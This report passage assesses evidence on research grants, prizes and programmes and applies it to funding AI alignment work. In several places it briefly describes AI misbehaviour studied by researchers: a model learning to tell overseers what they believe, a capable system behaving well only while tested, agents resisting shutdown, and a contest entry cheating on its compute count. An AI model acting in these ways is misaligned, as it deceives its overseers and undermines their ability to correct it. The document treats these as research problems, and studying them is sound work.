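Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, applied this approach to applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Similar applicants without the grant must then have published about 14 papers in the same period, so most of them must have found other money. The result measures what one NIH grant adds for a scientist who has other funding options, and probably understates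 what research funding achieves. It also applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff, not to those whose proposals reviewers rated highest.

Results elsewhere are similarly modest. In 2012 Benavente and colleagues found that grants from Chile's national research fund increased the number of papers but not their quality. In 2013 Lanser and colleagues found no effect from a Dutch programme of application-oriented research. Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) compared junior NIH applicants who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. Those who missed were more likely to leave the NIH system, but the ones who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the winners. This may be partly because the weaker scientists left, but the researchers concluded that their departure could not explain the whole difference.

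Money for a whole area of research seems to have clearer benefits. At the NIH, panels organised by scientific subject score the proposals, but institutes organised by disease pay for them. If one institute has more money to spare in a given year, it may fund a proposal while another institute rejects one with the same score. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat used these chance differences in funding in a 2019 study of patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million for an area led to two to three more patents. In an earlier version of the study, about half of the resulting patents concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

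These findings are compatible with Jacob and Lefgren's, because a scientist who loses one grant can often win another, while extra money for an area allows more work in total. Patents are only a rough measure of quality, and the study links them to grants through citations, which miss some connections. Still, the study suggests that a funder can choose an area and get useful results, even if it can't control where they turn out to be useful.

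### Competitive grants and block funding

Scientists in some countries can do research with block funding, which their institution receives as a general budget and distributes without a competition between proposals. In 2018 Jian Wang, You-Na Lee and John Walsh compared Japanese scientists' papers from block funding with papers from competitive project grants. They measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of cited journals was.

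The study found that competitive grants were associated with more novel papers among senior and male scientists, but with less novel ones among junior and female scientists. Franzoni and Veugelers summarise this mixed result as showing that creative, interdisciplinary work relied more often on block funding. The groups may differ because reviewers give established scientists more room to be unusual. But the projects compared also differed in many other ways, and scientists may keep their more unusual ideas for whichever funding has fewer conditions.

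AI companies' alignment teams already have something like block funding, and so do organisations that receive general support from an outside funder and choose what to work on.

### Whether a programme for risky research selects it

The European Research Council began in 2007 with the explicit aim of funding high-risk research that might have large benefits. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) checked whether it funded such research. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, applicants with a record of highly novel papers were less likely to win grants, even among the most cited applicants. The penalty was larger for early-career scientists, except those at top institutions. The council has since changed its stated mission to supporting excellent research more generally.

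Winning a grant had no significant effect on the novelty of senior scientists' later work. Early-career winners did produce more novel work than the losers, but partly because the losers cut back on it after being turned down, perhaps to prepare safer proposals for their next application. The gap between the two groups therefore overstates how much the grants encouraged novelty.

This study measured applicants' past papers instead of their proposals, and panels may have had good reasons to reject some of the proposals. In a 2026 study of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni found that individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, though, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than conventional ones with the same average score, a reduction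 of 7% to 9% relative to the overall success rate of 21.4%.

The difference suggests that panel discussion causes at least some of the harm, perhaps because a group tends to settle on proposals that nobody strongly dislikes. Several funders are trying "golden tickets", which let each panel member choose one proposal to fund regardless of what the others think. Simulations by Feliciani and colleagues suggest that golden tickets could help novel proposals, but nobody yet knows whether they produce more breakthroughs.

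### Programme directors with the power to choose

ARPA-E, an agency within the US Department of Energy, runs ARPA-style programmes, as Britain's ARIA does, and its programme directors don't have to follow reviewers' scores. Using the agency's internal records, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that the directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A funder that relied strictly on average scores would have rejected some of these.

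In a 2020 paper, Goldstein and Kearney described how ARPA-E manages the resulting risk. Directors follow projects closely, change budgets, deadlines and milestones as results come in, and can end projects that are going badly. This is good evidence that the agency behaves differently from a conventional funder, but not that its results are better, because there was no comparable set of risky projects that directors had left alone.

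In a separate 2020 study, Goldstein and other colleagues looked at 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. These companies patented more than both rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but had no strong advantage over the other start-ups. A study of 25 companies from a single year can't show whether the directors helped them or picked companies that would have patented a lot anyway.

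Giving staff the power to fund risky research without outside review doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Between 1990 and 2006 the National Science Foundation let its programme directors award small grants this way. Franzoni and Veugelers report that an evaluation by Wagner and Alexander found the scheme highly successful at producing transformative work, yet the directors routinely spent only a small part of the money available. A funder that hires bold managers may also need to make sure that failed projects don't damage the managers' careers.

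Franzoni and Veugelers think that funding in stages, with more money for projects that meet their milestones, suits research that can start small and be tested quickly. They consider such research unusual in the natural sciences, where equipment is often expensive. Much alignment research fits this description, since researchers can try a method on a small model within weeks. But success on a small model is a less reliable milestone than, for example, the energy a new battery stores.

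### Longer grants or larger ones

The economists Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size. They asked roughly 4,000 professors at American research universities to imagine winning a grant and say how it would change their research. The amount and the number of years varied at random, so professors who saw a long grant were not already bolder, on average, than those who saw a short one.

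Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure, perhaps because those without it could lose their jobs before a long grant ended. Longer and larger grants both made professors less concerned with speed, which suggests that scientists rush partly because they need to win the next grant. All these effects were small. The professors were also very unwilling to accept less money in exchange for a longer grant.

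Myers and Tham concluded that the terms of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for how recipients behave. If they are right, the Howard Hughes results look more like an effect of good selection. But professors may not know how they would use a grant they are only imagining, and a few extra years of hypothetical funding are a much weaker change than the whole Howard Hughes package. The survey is the better test of grant length alone, but the Howard Hughes study measured what scientists actually did.

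Evidence about tenure also complicates the case for giving scientists more security. In a 2025 study of more than 12,000 American academics, Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues found that people did more novel work after getting tenure but wrote fewer highly cited papers. Age and other duties could explain some of the decline. Still, if longer grants lead to more unusual research, more breakthroughs won't necessarily follow.

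The evidence on grant size is weaker. *Big Science vs. Little Science*, a study of Canadian researchers, found that those with larger grants had more scientific impact, but grant size accounted for at most 28% of the differences in impact. Good researchers tend to win larger grants, so the effect of the money itself may be even smaller.

### The price of a change of topic

All these schemes mostly support people in work they already wanted to do. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, asked how much money it takes to make scientists study something else. He studied targeted NIH competitions that each set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He used text-similarity software to compare each competition's topic with scientists' earlier papers, and checked who applied.

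The data contained more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a competition, and the scientist applied in only about one of every 1,800. Larger sums attracted more applicants, but the topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times as large an effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

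Myers estimated from these choices that scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their past work. That distance is short enough that most people outside virology would hardly notice it in the example in Myers's appendix. A virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, or move a little further and test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

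According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, scientists would want to expect roughly $4 million in return for changing their research by 30%. No common NIH grant is that large, yet changes of this size are common, so many scientists evidently make them for other reasons.

Myers also checked whether winners did what the NIH had paid for, by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Winners published more than losers and wrote papers closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. The programmes may still have been worth their extra cost, because they attracted more productive scientists.

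Myers's estimate of what it costs to move scientists to other topics could be too high if the NIH put more money behind topics that scientists disliked, because he would then underestimate how strongly money attracts them. Officials told him that they often used these competitions to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and scientists may have had good reasons to leave those gaps.

Scientists may also be right to resist changing direction. In a 2025 study of millions of papers and patents, Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had. This "pivot penalty" has grown over time, and it also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19 research during the pandemic, when they had an obvious reason to change topic. A funder may therefore pay a lot for a change of direction and get weaker research at first.

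### What carries over to alignment

Nearly all of these studies are from biomedicine, measure success by citations, and follow scientists for years, often a decade or more. Citations are a doubtful measure of success in alignment, as sparse autoencoders showed when they became popular and then partly fell out of favor. Biomedical laboratories also need animals, equipment and long experiments. Alignment researchers can often finish a project in months and publish it within a week of finishing, so the benefits of better funding terms might show sooner.

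The Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of the scientists they were compared with, so a similar programme that began in 2027 might show no advantage until 2031 or 2032. A funder who expects transformative AI before then has little reason to copy the programme in full. The funder could still copy the cheaper parts, such as letting grantees change projects without asking permission, although nobody has tested those parts separately.

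An alignment funder could run that test itself. After choosing its grantees, it could draw lots to give some of them two years of funding and the others four, with the same amount of money per year. As in a lottery among proposals, the two groups would differ only by chance, apart from their funding. The longer grants would cost more in total, so the test would compare two extra years of support with none. A funder needs that comparison to decide how long to make its grants. With 30 people in each group, the test would detect only a large difference.

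Rejection may also harm alignment researchers more than it harmed Jacob and Lefgren's NIH applicants. Most of those applicants found other support, but an alignment researcher turned down by Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, may have to change topic or take a job at an AI company. A single funding decision would then matter more in alignment than the NIH results suggest.

Myers's result matters most for funders who want to bring in scientists from other fields. At $4 million each, persuading 100 established researchers to change their work by 30% would cost $400 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. The actual cost would probably be lower. Myers's figure comes partly from laboratory equipment, which he notes can cost more than $100,000 for a single piece, while a mathematician who moves into alignment can keep the same office and computer. Some scientists will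 also need much less persuasion than the NIH's topics required, because they are worried about AI or because the subject has become fashionable.

Expertise and reputation are harder to transfer than equipment, though, and the steep effect of similarity suggests a funder should recruit from nearby fields. A call for work on formal verification will probably draw more good applicants from that field than a general call to "solve alignment". The funder could also pay for a year of retraining with no papers expected, which might reduce the pivot penalty. In 2019, Myers knew of no grant solely for scientists to change the focus of their laboratories.

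PhD students and recent graduates may be cheaper to attract, since they have less specialised work to abandon, but Myers studied scientists who already had publications, so the results don't show how much cheaper. They also need more supervision than established scientists from other fields. An established scientist could return to her old subject after five years, but a funder whose plans end by then wouldn't lose much.

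## Prizes for research results

Unlike a grant, a prize pays scientists only after they have found something. An inducement prize should work better than a grant when the funder can state the goal and check whether someone has reached it, but doesn't know who could reach it or how. Entrants must also be able to cover their own costs while they work, which is easier for a mathematician with a university salary than for a student who needs $50,000 of computing time.

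In 1983 the economist Brian Wright compared prizes with patents and research contracts. With contracts, the funder decides how many teams work on a problem, but it needs to know roughly as much as the researchers do about the costs and the chances of success. A prize makes use of what only the researchers know, because they will enter only if they think they have a good chance. But too many may enter, because each entrant ignores how it lowers the others' chances.

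### How many entrants a prize can support

Suppose a funder offers $1 million for a result that is worth $1 million to it. Each attempt costs $50,000 and has an independent 10% chance of success, and if several entrants succeed, they draw lots for the money. With N entrants, each can expect to win

$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ) / N.

If a funder offers a $1 million prize for a result it values at $1 million, and each attempt costs $50,000 and has an independent 10% chance of success, each entrant can expect to win about $50,900 on average with 16 entrants and $49,000 with 17. If people enter as long as they expect to cover their costs, there will be 16 entrants. Together they spend $800,000 and have an 81% chance of producing the result. But the sixteenth entrant raises that chance by only two percentage points, which is worth about $21,000 to the funder, less than the attempt costs. A funder that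 paid for the attempts directly would stop at seven. If the result were worth $10 million to the funder, all 16 attempts would be worthwhile.

Each of the 16 entrants has about a 95% chance of losing $50,000, so entering makes sense only for people who can afford the loss. The prize may therefore attract people with savings or an employer willing to fund them, who don't always have the best ideas.

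Michael Kremer, another economist, proposed a variant for vaccines. Donors would promise in advance to subsidise each dose that poor countries chose to take, so a company could not collect the money for a vaccine that passed a test but nobody wanted. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines on these terms, and companies later supplied dozens of countries. The vaccines were already on sale or in late development, so the scheme tested the promise's effect on production and delivery more than on discovery. An alignment funder could similarly pay each time a major AI company adopted a method. But companies also adopt methods because the methods help sell products, as they did with human feedback, so adoption would be an imperfect sign of safety.

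### Clocks, ploughs and software

In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. A navigator can work out longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known place. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock that is two minutes off puts the longitude off by half a degree, and no clock could then stay that accurate through weeks at sea. Many astronomers expected the answer to come from observations of the moon. John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, built a watch that was only about 39 seconds off after a voyage to Barbados in 1764.

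The Board of Longitude, which administered the prize, refused to pay Harrison in full. The law required a method that was "practicable and useful at sea", and the board doubted that one extraordinary watch counted as a method. In 1765 Parliament offered him half the money if he explained how the watch worked, and the other half if other makers could copy it. Nevil Maskelyne, who joined the board that year as Astronomer Royal, favoured the rival method based on the moon. Harrison received another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80, after appealing to the king and Parliament.

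The longitude prize shows that a funder can name a goal even when it would not have picked the winner. It didn't test whether entrants can fund their own work, because the board had been giving Harrison grants since 1737. The board's concern about his watch was also reasonable, since accuracy to half a degree of longitude was easy to check, but the navy also needed something that ordinary workshops could make in large numbers.

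Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas (2012) studied competitions for farm equipment that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. For some of that time the society rotated the categories on a fixed schedule, so it wasn't just following whichever technology was already advancing. Prizes brought in many more entries, and the quality of patents in the same categories rose. Medals mattered more than cash, probably because manufacturers could advertise them. Some organisers in AI now rely on recognition alone. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a 2026 contest to predict which test questions an AI system will answer correctly, lists conference presentations and authorship of a joint paper as its rewards.

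In a 2011 study of more than 9,000 software contests on the platform TopCoder, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani found that average performance fell as the number of competitors rose, apparently because each had less reason to try hard. On the most uncertain problems, however, more competitors improved the best result, for the same reason that several parallel projects are more likely than one to include a success. A funder that wants one breakthrough can therefore accept many low-effort entries, provided that someone has time to read them.

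Recognition prizes may steer a field without setting a goal in advance. Ching Jin, Yifang Ma and Brian Uzzi (2021) compared scientific topics associated with a prize with similar topics that had none. In the five to ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers and gained 37% more newcomers. Differences in research funding didn't explain this growth, which was stronger when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money.

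It is less clear that the prizes caused the growth. The comparison topics had similar records before the award, but prize committees hear about unpublished results and know which laboratories are hiring, which publication counts don't show. Willis's team found that topics that later won prizes often looked unusual years beforehand. If a committee couldn't choose between two finalists, it could draw lots, and researchers could compare how the two topics grew afterward. That would be a much better test of the prize's effect.

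### What alignment's own prizes bought

Alignment has had several prizes, all of them small next to its grants:

| Prize | What it was for | Entries | Money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–18 | Any new work on alignment | About 100 in four rounds | $60,000 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | Ways to train a model to report what it knows | 197 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Tasks on which larger language models do worse | More than 80 | $55,000 |
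| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–23 | Ideas on two problems, unintended goals and shutdown | 118 | About $66,000 |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | Better estimates of a random network's average output | Open contest | At least $100,000 planned |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | Good existing work on AI that accepts correction | No entry needed | $75,000 by September |

The four contests that began between 2017 and 2022 awarded about $455,000 in total. Coefficient Giving committed more than 700 times as much in August 2026 alone, so the contests' record is weak evidence of what a $10 million prize would do.

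The AI Alignment Prize had the most loosely defined question. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the first round a success after it drew more than 40 entries, and they awarded $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. The second round drew 37 entries, and Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on how a learning system's objective can go wrong. Participation then fell sharply, with 12 participants in the third round (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) and ten entries in the fourth (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement*). Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they ended the prize because fewer people were taking part each time.

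The theory of entry would not have predicted this fall in entries. Awards averaged less than $375 per entry in the first round and $2,000 in the fourth, so the prize should have become more attractive. A commenter on *Announcement* suggested that newcomers had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked too polished to match. Some entrants may also have submitted ideas they already had and then run out.

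Two entries shared first place in the last round. Alexander Turner proposed penalising an AI system for actions that change how well it could achieve other goals, to discourage harmful side effects. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote a series on how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. Turner and his colleagues later tested his method in more complex simulations, and the series became a common introduction to theoretical alignment research. Neither seems to have changed how companies train their models. Demski and Garrabrant were already employed to do such research, so they might have written much the same series without the prize.

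Paul Christiano, who had funded the AI Alignment Prize, also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that offered larger prizes for work on a harder problem. Entrants had to propose a training strategy that would make an AI system report what it knows. In one example, a system guarding a diamond knows that a thief has replaced it with a convincing fake, but people watching the camera see nothing wrong. If they train the system by rewarding answers they believe, it may learn either to tell the truth or to say whatever a person would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that this training does not favor the truth.

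The organisers could not test the proposals on a system that knew more than they did. For each strategy, they tried to describe a case in which it would fail, and Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* reports that they had done this for every strategy of their own. Proposals could therefore win money without solving the problem. The Alignment Research Center gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000.

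None of the proposals settled the question. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still uses it as an example of alignment work that is hard to supervise, unlike failures that public benchmarks can measure. The contest was probably more useful for finding people. Jacob Hilton, a winner listed in *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, is now a researcher at the center.

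One winner also tried to correct for the way prizes credit the person who finishes an idea and overlook whoever inspired it. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier remark by another participant, Scott Viteri, and he asked the center to give Viteri 25% of his prize. He based the figure on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and half the idea's value if he comes second, so his average is a quarter.

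The Inverse Scaling Prize had a much clearer target. Entrants had to find important tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers' paper, they submitted a set of test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from GPT-3 models of several sizes. The prizes were worth up to $250,000 in total, including a grand prize of $100,000. The judges awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each and left most of the money unspent, which is appropriate when the results are modest.

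Many of the winning results did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), later revised to cover all 11 winning tasks, reported that performance on six of them recovered in larger models. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the 11 tasks still showed a steady decline. In March 2023 OpenAI showed that GPT-4 had reversed the trend on one winning task, judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. The entrants had found real patterns in the models of 2022, and developers could use the tasks to test later models, but most of the patterns were a poor guide to how larger models would perform.

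The AI Alignment Awards covered two older problems. The first was goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a program trained to reach a coin at the end of a video game level may run to the end even when someone has moved the coin. The second was how to build an agent that does useful work without resisting shutdown or trying to cause it. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* advertised up to $100,000 for anyone who made progress, and Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 towards the shutdown contest. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023) announced seven main prizes, the largest of which was $16,000.

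That prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. He proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try either to prevent its own shutdown or to cause it. As a solution, he proposed an agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, even if someone adds a small bonus to either. Thornley has since published the theory in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave this way.

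The winning work with the most practical influence was probably by Ethan Perez and three colleagues, who used language models to write 154 sets of tests for other language models. Developers now do this routinely. But the research was done at Anthropic, which presumably would have funded it without a $6,000 prize. Jan Betley received an honourable mention in the shutdown contest and later, with Owain Evans and others, reported emergent misalignment. That may be a coincidence, or a sign that able people get recognised in small contests before they do their best work.

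Neither problem is solved. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a later paper by Rubi Hudson, states that earlier research had not specified goals that both accept correction and perform as well as the alternatives. It offers a way to convert almost any goal into one that does both. The contest's target may also have been slightly wrong. In the comments on the results, Ryan Carey, who had won $2,500 in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, argued that an agent could meet the usual definition of corrigibility and still not be guaranteed safe. He proposed a different property that starts with obeying an instruction to shut down.

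### A target that can be checked may not be the one that matters

Carey's objection applies generally to inducement prizes in alignment. The Inverse Scaling Prize had the easiest target to check, and most of its results were soon out of date. Honest reporting by a system that knows more than its judges probably matters far more, but the judges can't directly test for it. They are in the same position as the rater with 40,000 lines of code, and a large prize would strongly encourage entrants to produce something that merely looks right.

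A contest with a clear target can move quickly. OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that 3,543 teams entered the main puzzle category of the ARC Prize (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center). Entrants had to build a system that works out the rule behind unfamiliar visual puzzles from a few examples. Four teams passed 85%, a score nobody had reached in the competition before, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. But the contest measures what AI can do, and nobody has an equally good measure of whether a system is safe.

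The Alignment Research Center is trying to find a question that can be scored and still leads to important results. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, June 2026) invites entrants to estimate the average output of a small neural network with random weights and eight hidden layers of 256 units each. They must estimate E[M(X)] as accurately as possible with limited computation, where M is the network and X is a random input drawn from a normal distribution. The obvious method is to run the network on n random inputs and average the results, which gives a squared error proportional to 1/n. The organisers expect better methods to calculate their estimates from the weights.

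They chose this question because a very capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope that researchers could one day estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure from its internal workings, without waiting to see a failure, and then train the model to reduce that probability.

The contest is several steps from that goal. The center's existing methods beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows, and trained networks are harder still. Someone could win with a method that never works on a trained model. The organisers describe their approach as a bet. They also warn that a program could cheat by altering its count of the computation it has used. But they consider this contest closer to their main research than their earlier contests, and in a footnote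 Hilton and colleagues call the contest on latent knowledge "more pedagogical".

A precise question can also get a clear answer without a prize. The center had conjectured that some method could always beat sampling by enough to keep the sum of its squared errors finite as computation increases. With sampling, the squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows without limit. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that several methods achieve a finite sum for particular problems, but that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample during a collaboration between OpenAI and the center. Researchers no longer need to look for an improvement that works everywhere, though they still don't know how well such methods will work on trained models.

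### Partial progress and expert judges

A funder can reward steps towards a goal that nobody can reach or verify yet. In August 2026, XPRIZE awarded $1 million to each of ten teams in a $101 million contest to restore muscle, cognition and immune function in older people (XPRIZE, 2026). Judges chose the teams for their scientific reasoning and their readiness for clinical trials, before anyone had shown that a treatment met the goal. Such awards help teams that can't fund their own work, as the Board of Longitude's early grants helped Harrison. But the funder must then choose among promising plans, as grant reviewers do.

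Feedback is a less expensive way to help entrants. Those in the first round of the Inverse Scaling Prize received reviewers' comments and results from more models, and could improve their entries for the second round. Such feedback would be useful to newcomers to alignment, who seldom get detailed comments from experienced researchers, but those researchers have little time to give it.

Expert judges can also recognise value that no score captures. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards used expert judges because they thought the two problems were not yet defined precisely enough for exact grading. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* quotes John Wentworth's comment that one $11,000 winner's proposal itself wasn't "particularly promising", but that the entrant understood part of the problem unusually well. Such understanding is a sensible reason to award a prize, but rewarding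 it is almost the opposite of paying only for results.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest shows how much a prize can depend on who judges it. The contest sought essays that might change the funder's views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It drew 135 submissions, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, and Open Philanthropy paid the winners $225,000 in all. Schukraft said in the discussion that other staff might have picked different winners, and that the entries had not changed the judges' views very much. The judges were looking for the best challenges to their own views, so they could admire an essay without agreeing with it. A funder could learn how much the outcome depends on the judges by giving the same entries to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did with conference papers.

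### Paying after the fact

With retroactive funding, the funder pays for work that has already turned out well. It doesn't have to describe the result in advance, so it can reward a breakthrough that nobody thought to ask for. But it does have to recognise the result, and how long that takes determines how soon it can pay with any confidence.

*Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a fund that planned to give at least $200,000 that year for research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. About half the money was for ordinary grants and half for prizes that need no application. The fund's manager, Max Harms, argues that finished work is easier to judge than a proposal, and that in some cases a prize buys more research per dollar because many people try for it.

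By the end of September the fund had awarded $27,000 in a first round and $48,000 in a second. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) lists about two dozen winners, who received an average of around $3,000 each. The largest award in the second round, $14,000, went to Hudson for the method of converting goals, which Harms called perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though not a huge leap. Harms left out several of the best-known researchers to help less established people, and acknowledged that the awards reflected only his own judgement.

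These payments can't have caused work that was already finished, but they could encourage future research if people expect more of them, which is why Harms hopes to make the prizes regular, predictable and large. A researcher who needs a salary this year still has to find it somewhere else. The same fund's grants drew more than 100 applications for about $2.5 million, and *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* reports that only eight succeeded, sharing $132,000.

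One proposed solution is an impact certificate, in which the researcher sells an investor the right to any future prize and uses the money to do the work. Suppose the work has a 10% chance of winning $500,000, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The certificate is worth about $41,000 today if the prize would come in two years, but only about $19,000 if it would take ten. Investors would also want to know that the fund will still exist by then, which Harms's fund does not guarantee.

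Certificates leave investors, rather than the funder, to predict which research will prove valuable. This could be an improvement if some investors are good at judging research, because they can profit from being right when reviewers are wrong. The AI Alignment Prize had too few entrants to suggest that many such investors are ready to take part, though larger sums might attract them.

Retroactive prizes can also encourage risks that a careful funder would refuse. In 2022 Owen Cotton-Barratt and a forum writer called Ofer pointed out that an investor gains if a project turns out well but doesn't pay for the damage if it turns out badly. A project with a 10% chance of doing great good and a 20% chance of doing equal harm could therefore be a good investment. The choice of subject can also be contentious. A commenter on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* argued that research on corrigibility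 does more harm than good, because obedient AI could give terrible power to whoever controls it. Harms replied that he had already set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility and might reward a strong case against the research itself.

A funder could refuse to reward a success that began as a reckless gamble. Its judges would then have to estimate, after the fact, how likely the project had been to do harm. Knowing that the project turned out well would make it harder to judge that risk fairly.

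## The record of alignment funding programmes

Prizes account for very little alignment funding. Far more has gone through company teams, government programmes and grants. Five programmes that began between 2023 and 2026 have enough of a public record to examine, and their plans covered quite different things.

| Programme | Began | Money | What it planned | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
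| Superalignment (OpenAI) | July 2023 | A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured | A particular result within four years | Ended in May 2024 |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | Mid-2024 | £59 million | AI with mathematical safety guarantees | New aims; due to finish at the end of 2027 |
| 2025 call (Open Philanthropy) | Early 2025 | About $40 million expected | Research directions | Closed |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | July 2025 | £27 million | Projects from many disciplines | 60 projects funded; no second round |
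| Resolution (non-profit) | June 2026 | Up to $160 million | Many approaches in one organisation | Hiring |

### A deadline and a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI came closest to planning a particular result. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

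The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To train it, the team would use other AI systems to help people judge its answers. The team would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the system's internals. To test its methods, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check that the methods caught them.

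OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem would include convincing machine learning and safety researchers that it was solved. This was sensible, but it made the 2027 deadline harder to meet. Human feedback took about five years to become generally accepted, so even a correct solution found by 2027 might not have persuaded researchers until much later.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to this, and that senior managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

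The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get the same amount every year or most of it in the fourth. The total was fixed at 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been only 2.5% of it by July 2026.

Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who ran the company, thanked Leike and described a different approach that put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about making future ones safe.

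Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said it had existed from the beginning, and both accounts may be right. Several sources thought that only Sutskever had enough influence to get computing power for the team, and a four-year plan is fragile if it depends on one person's influence.

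In a December 2023 paper, the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4 on language tasks. With the best training method, GPT-4 performed at a level roughly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below its full ability. Members of the team also trained a large sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, and OpenAI published the work in June 2024. Both results were respectable, but neither was near the team's stated goal.

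The Superalignment team had ten months and far less computing power than OpenAI had promised, so its record can't establish whether four years would have been enough. It does show how easily a company can withdraw from its own programme. An outside grantee usually has a signed agreement, while an internal team has to win its budget again every quarter. To make a promise of computing power credible, a company could state the number of chip-hours per quarter and let an outsider check the records.

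### How ARIA changed its plan

Safeguarded AI began with a similarly specific aim. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use mathematical models of the world to check what other AI agents might do. It hoped for numerical safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One strand of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would try them in real industries.

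The programme also had a political aim. Its current director, Nora Ammann, says in *Safeguarded AI* that the 2024 plan was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

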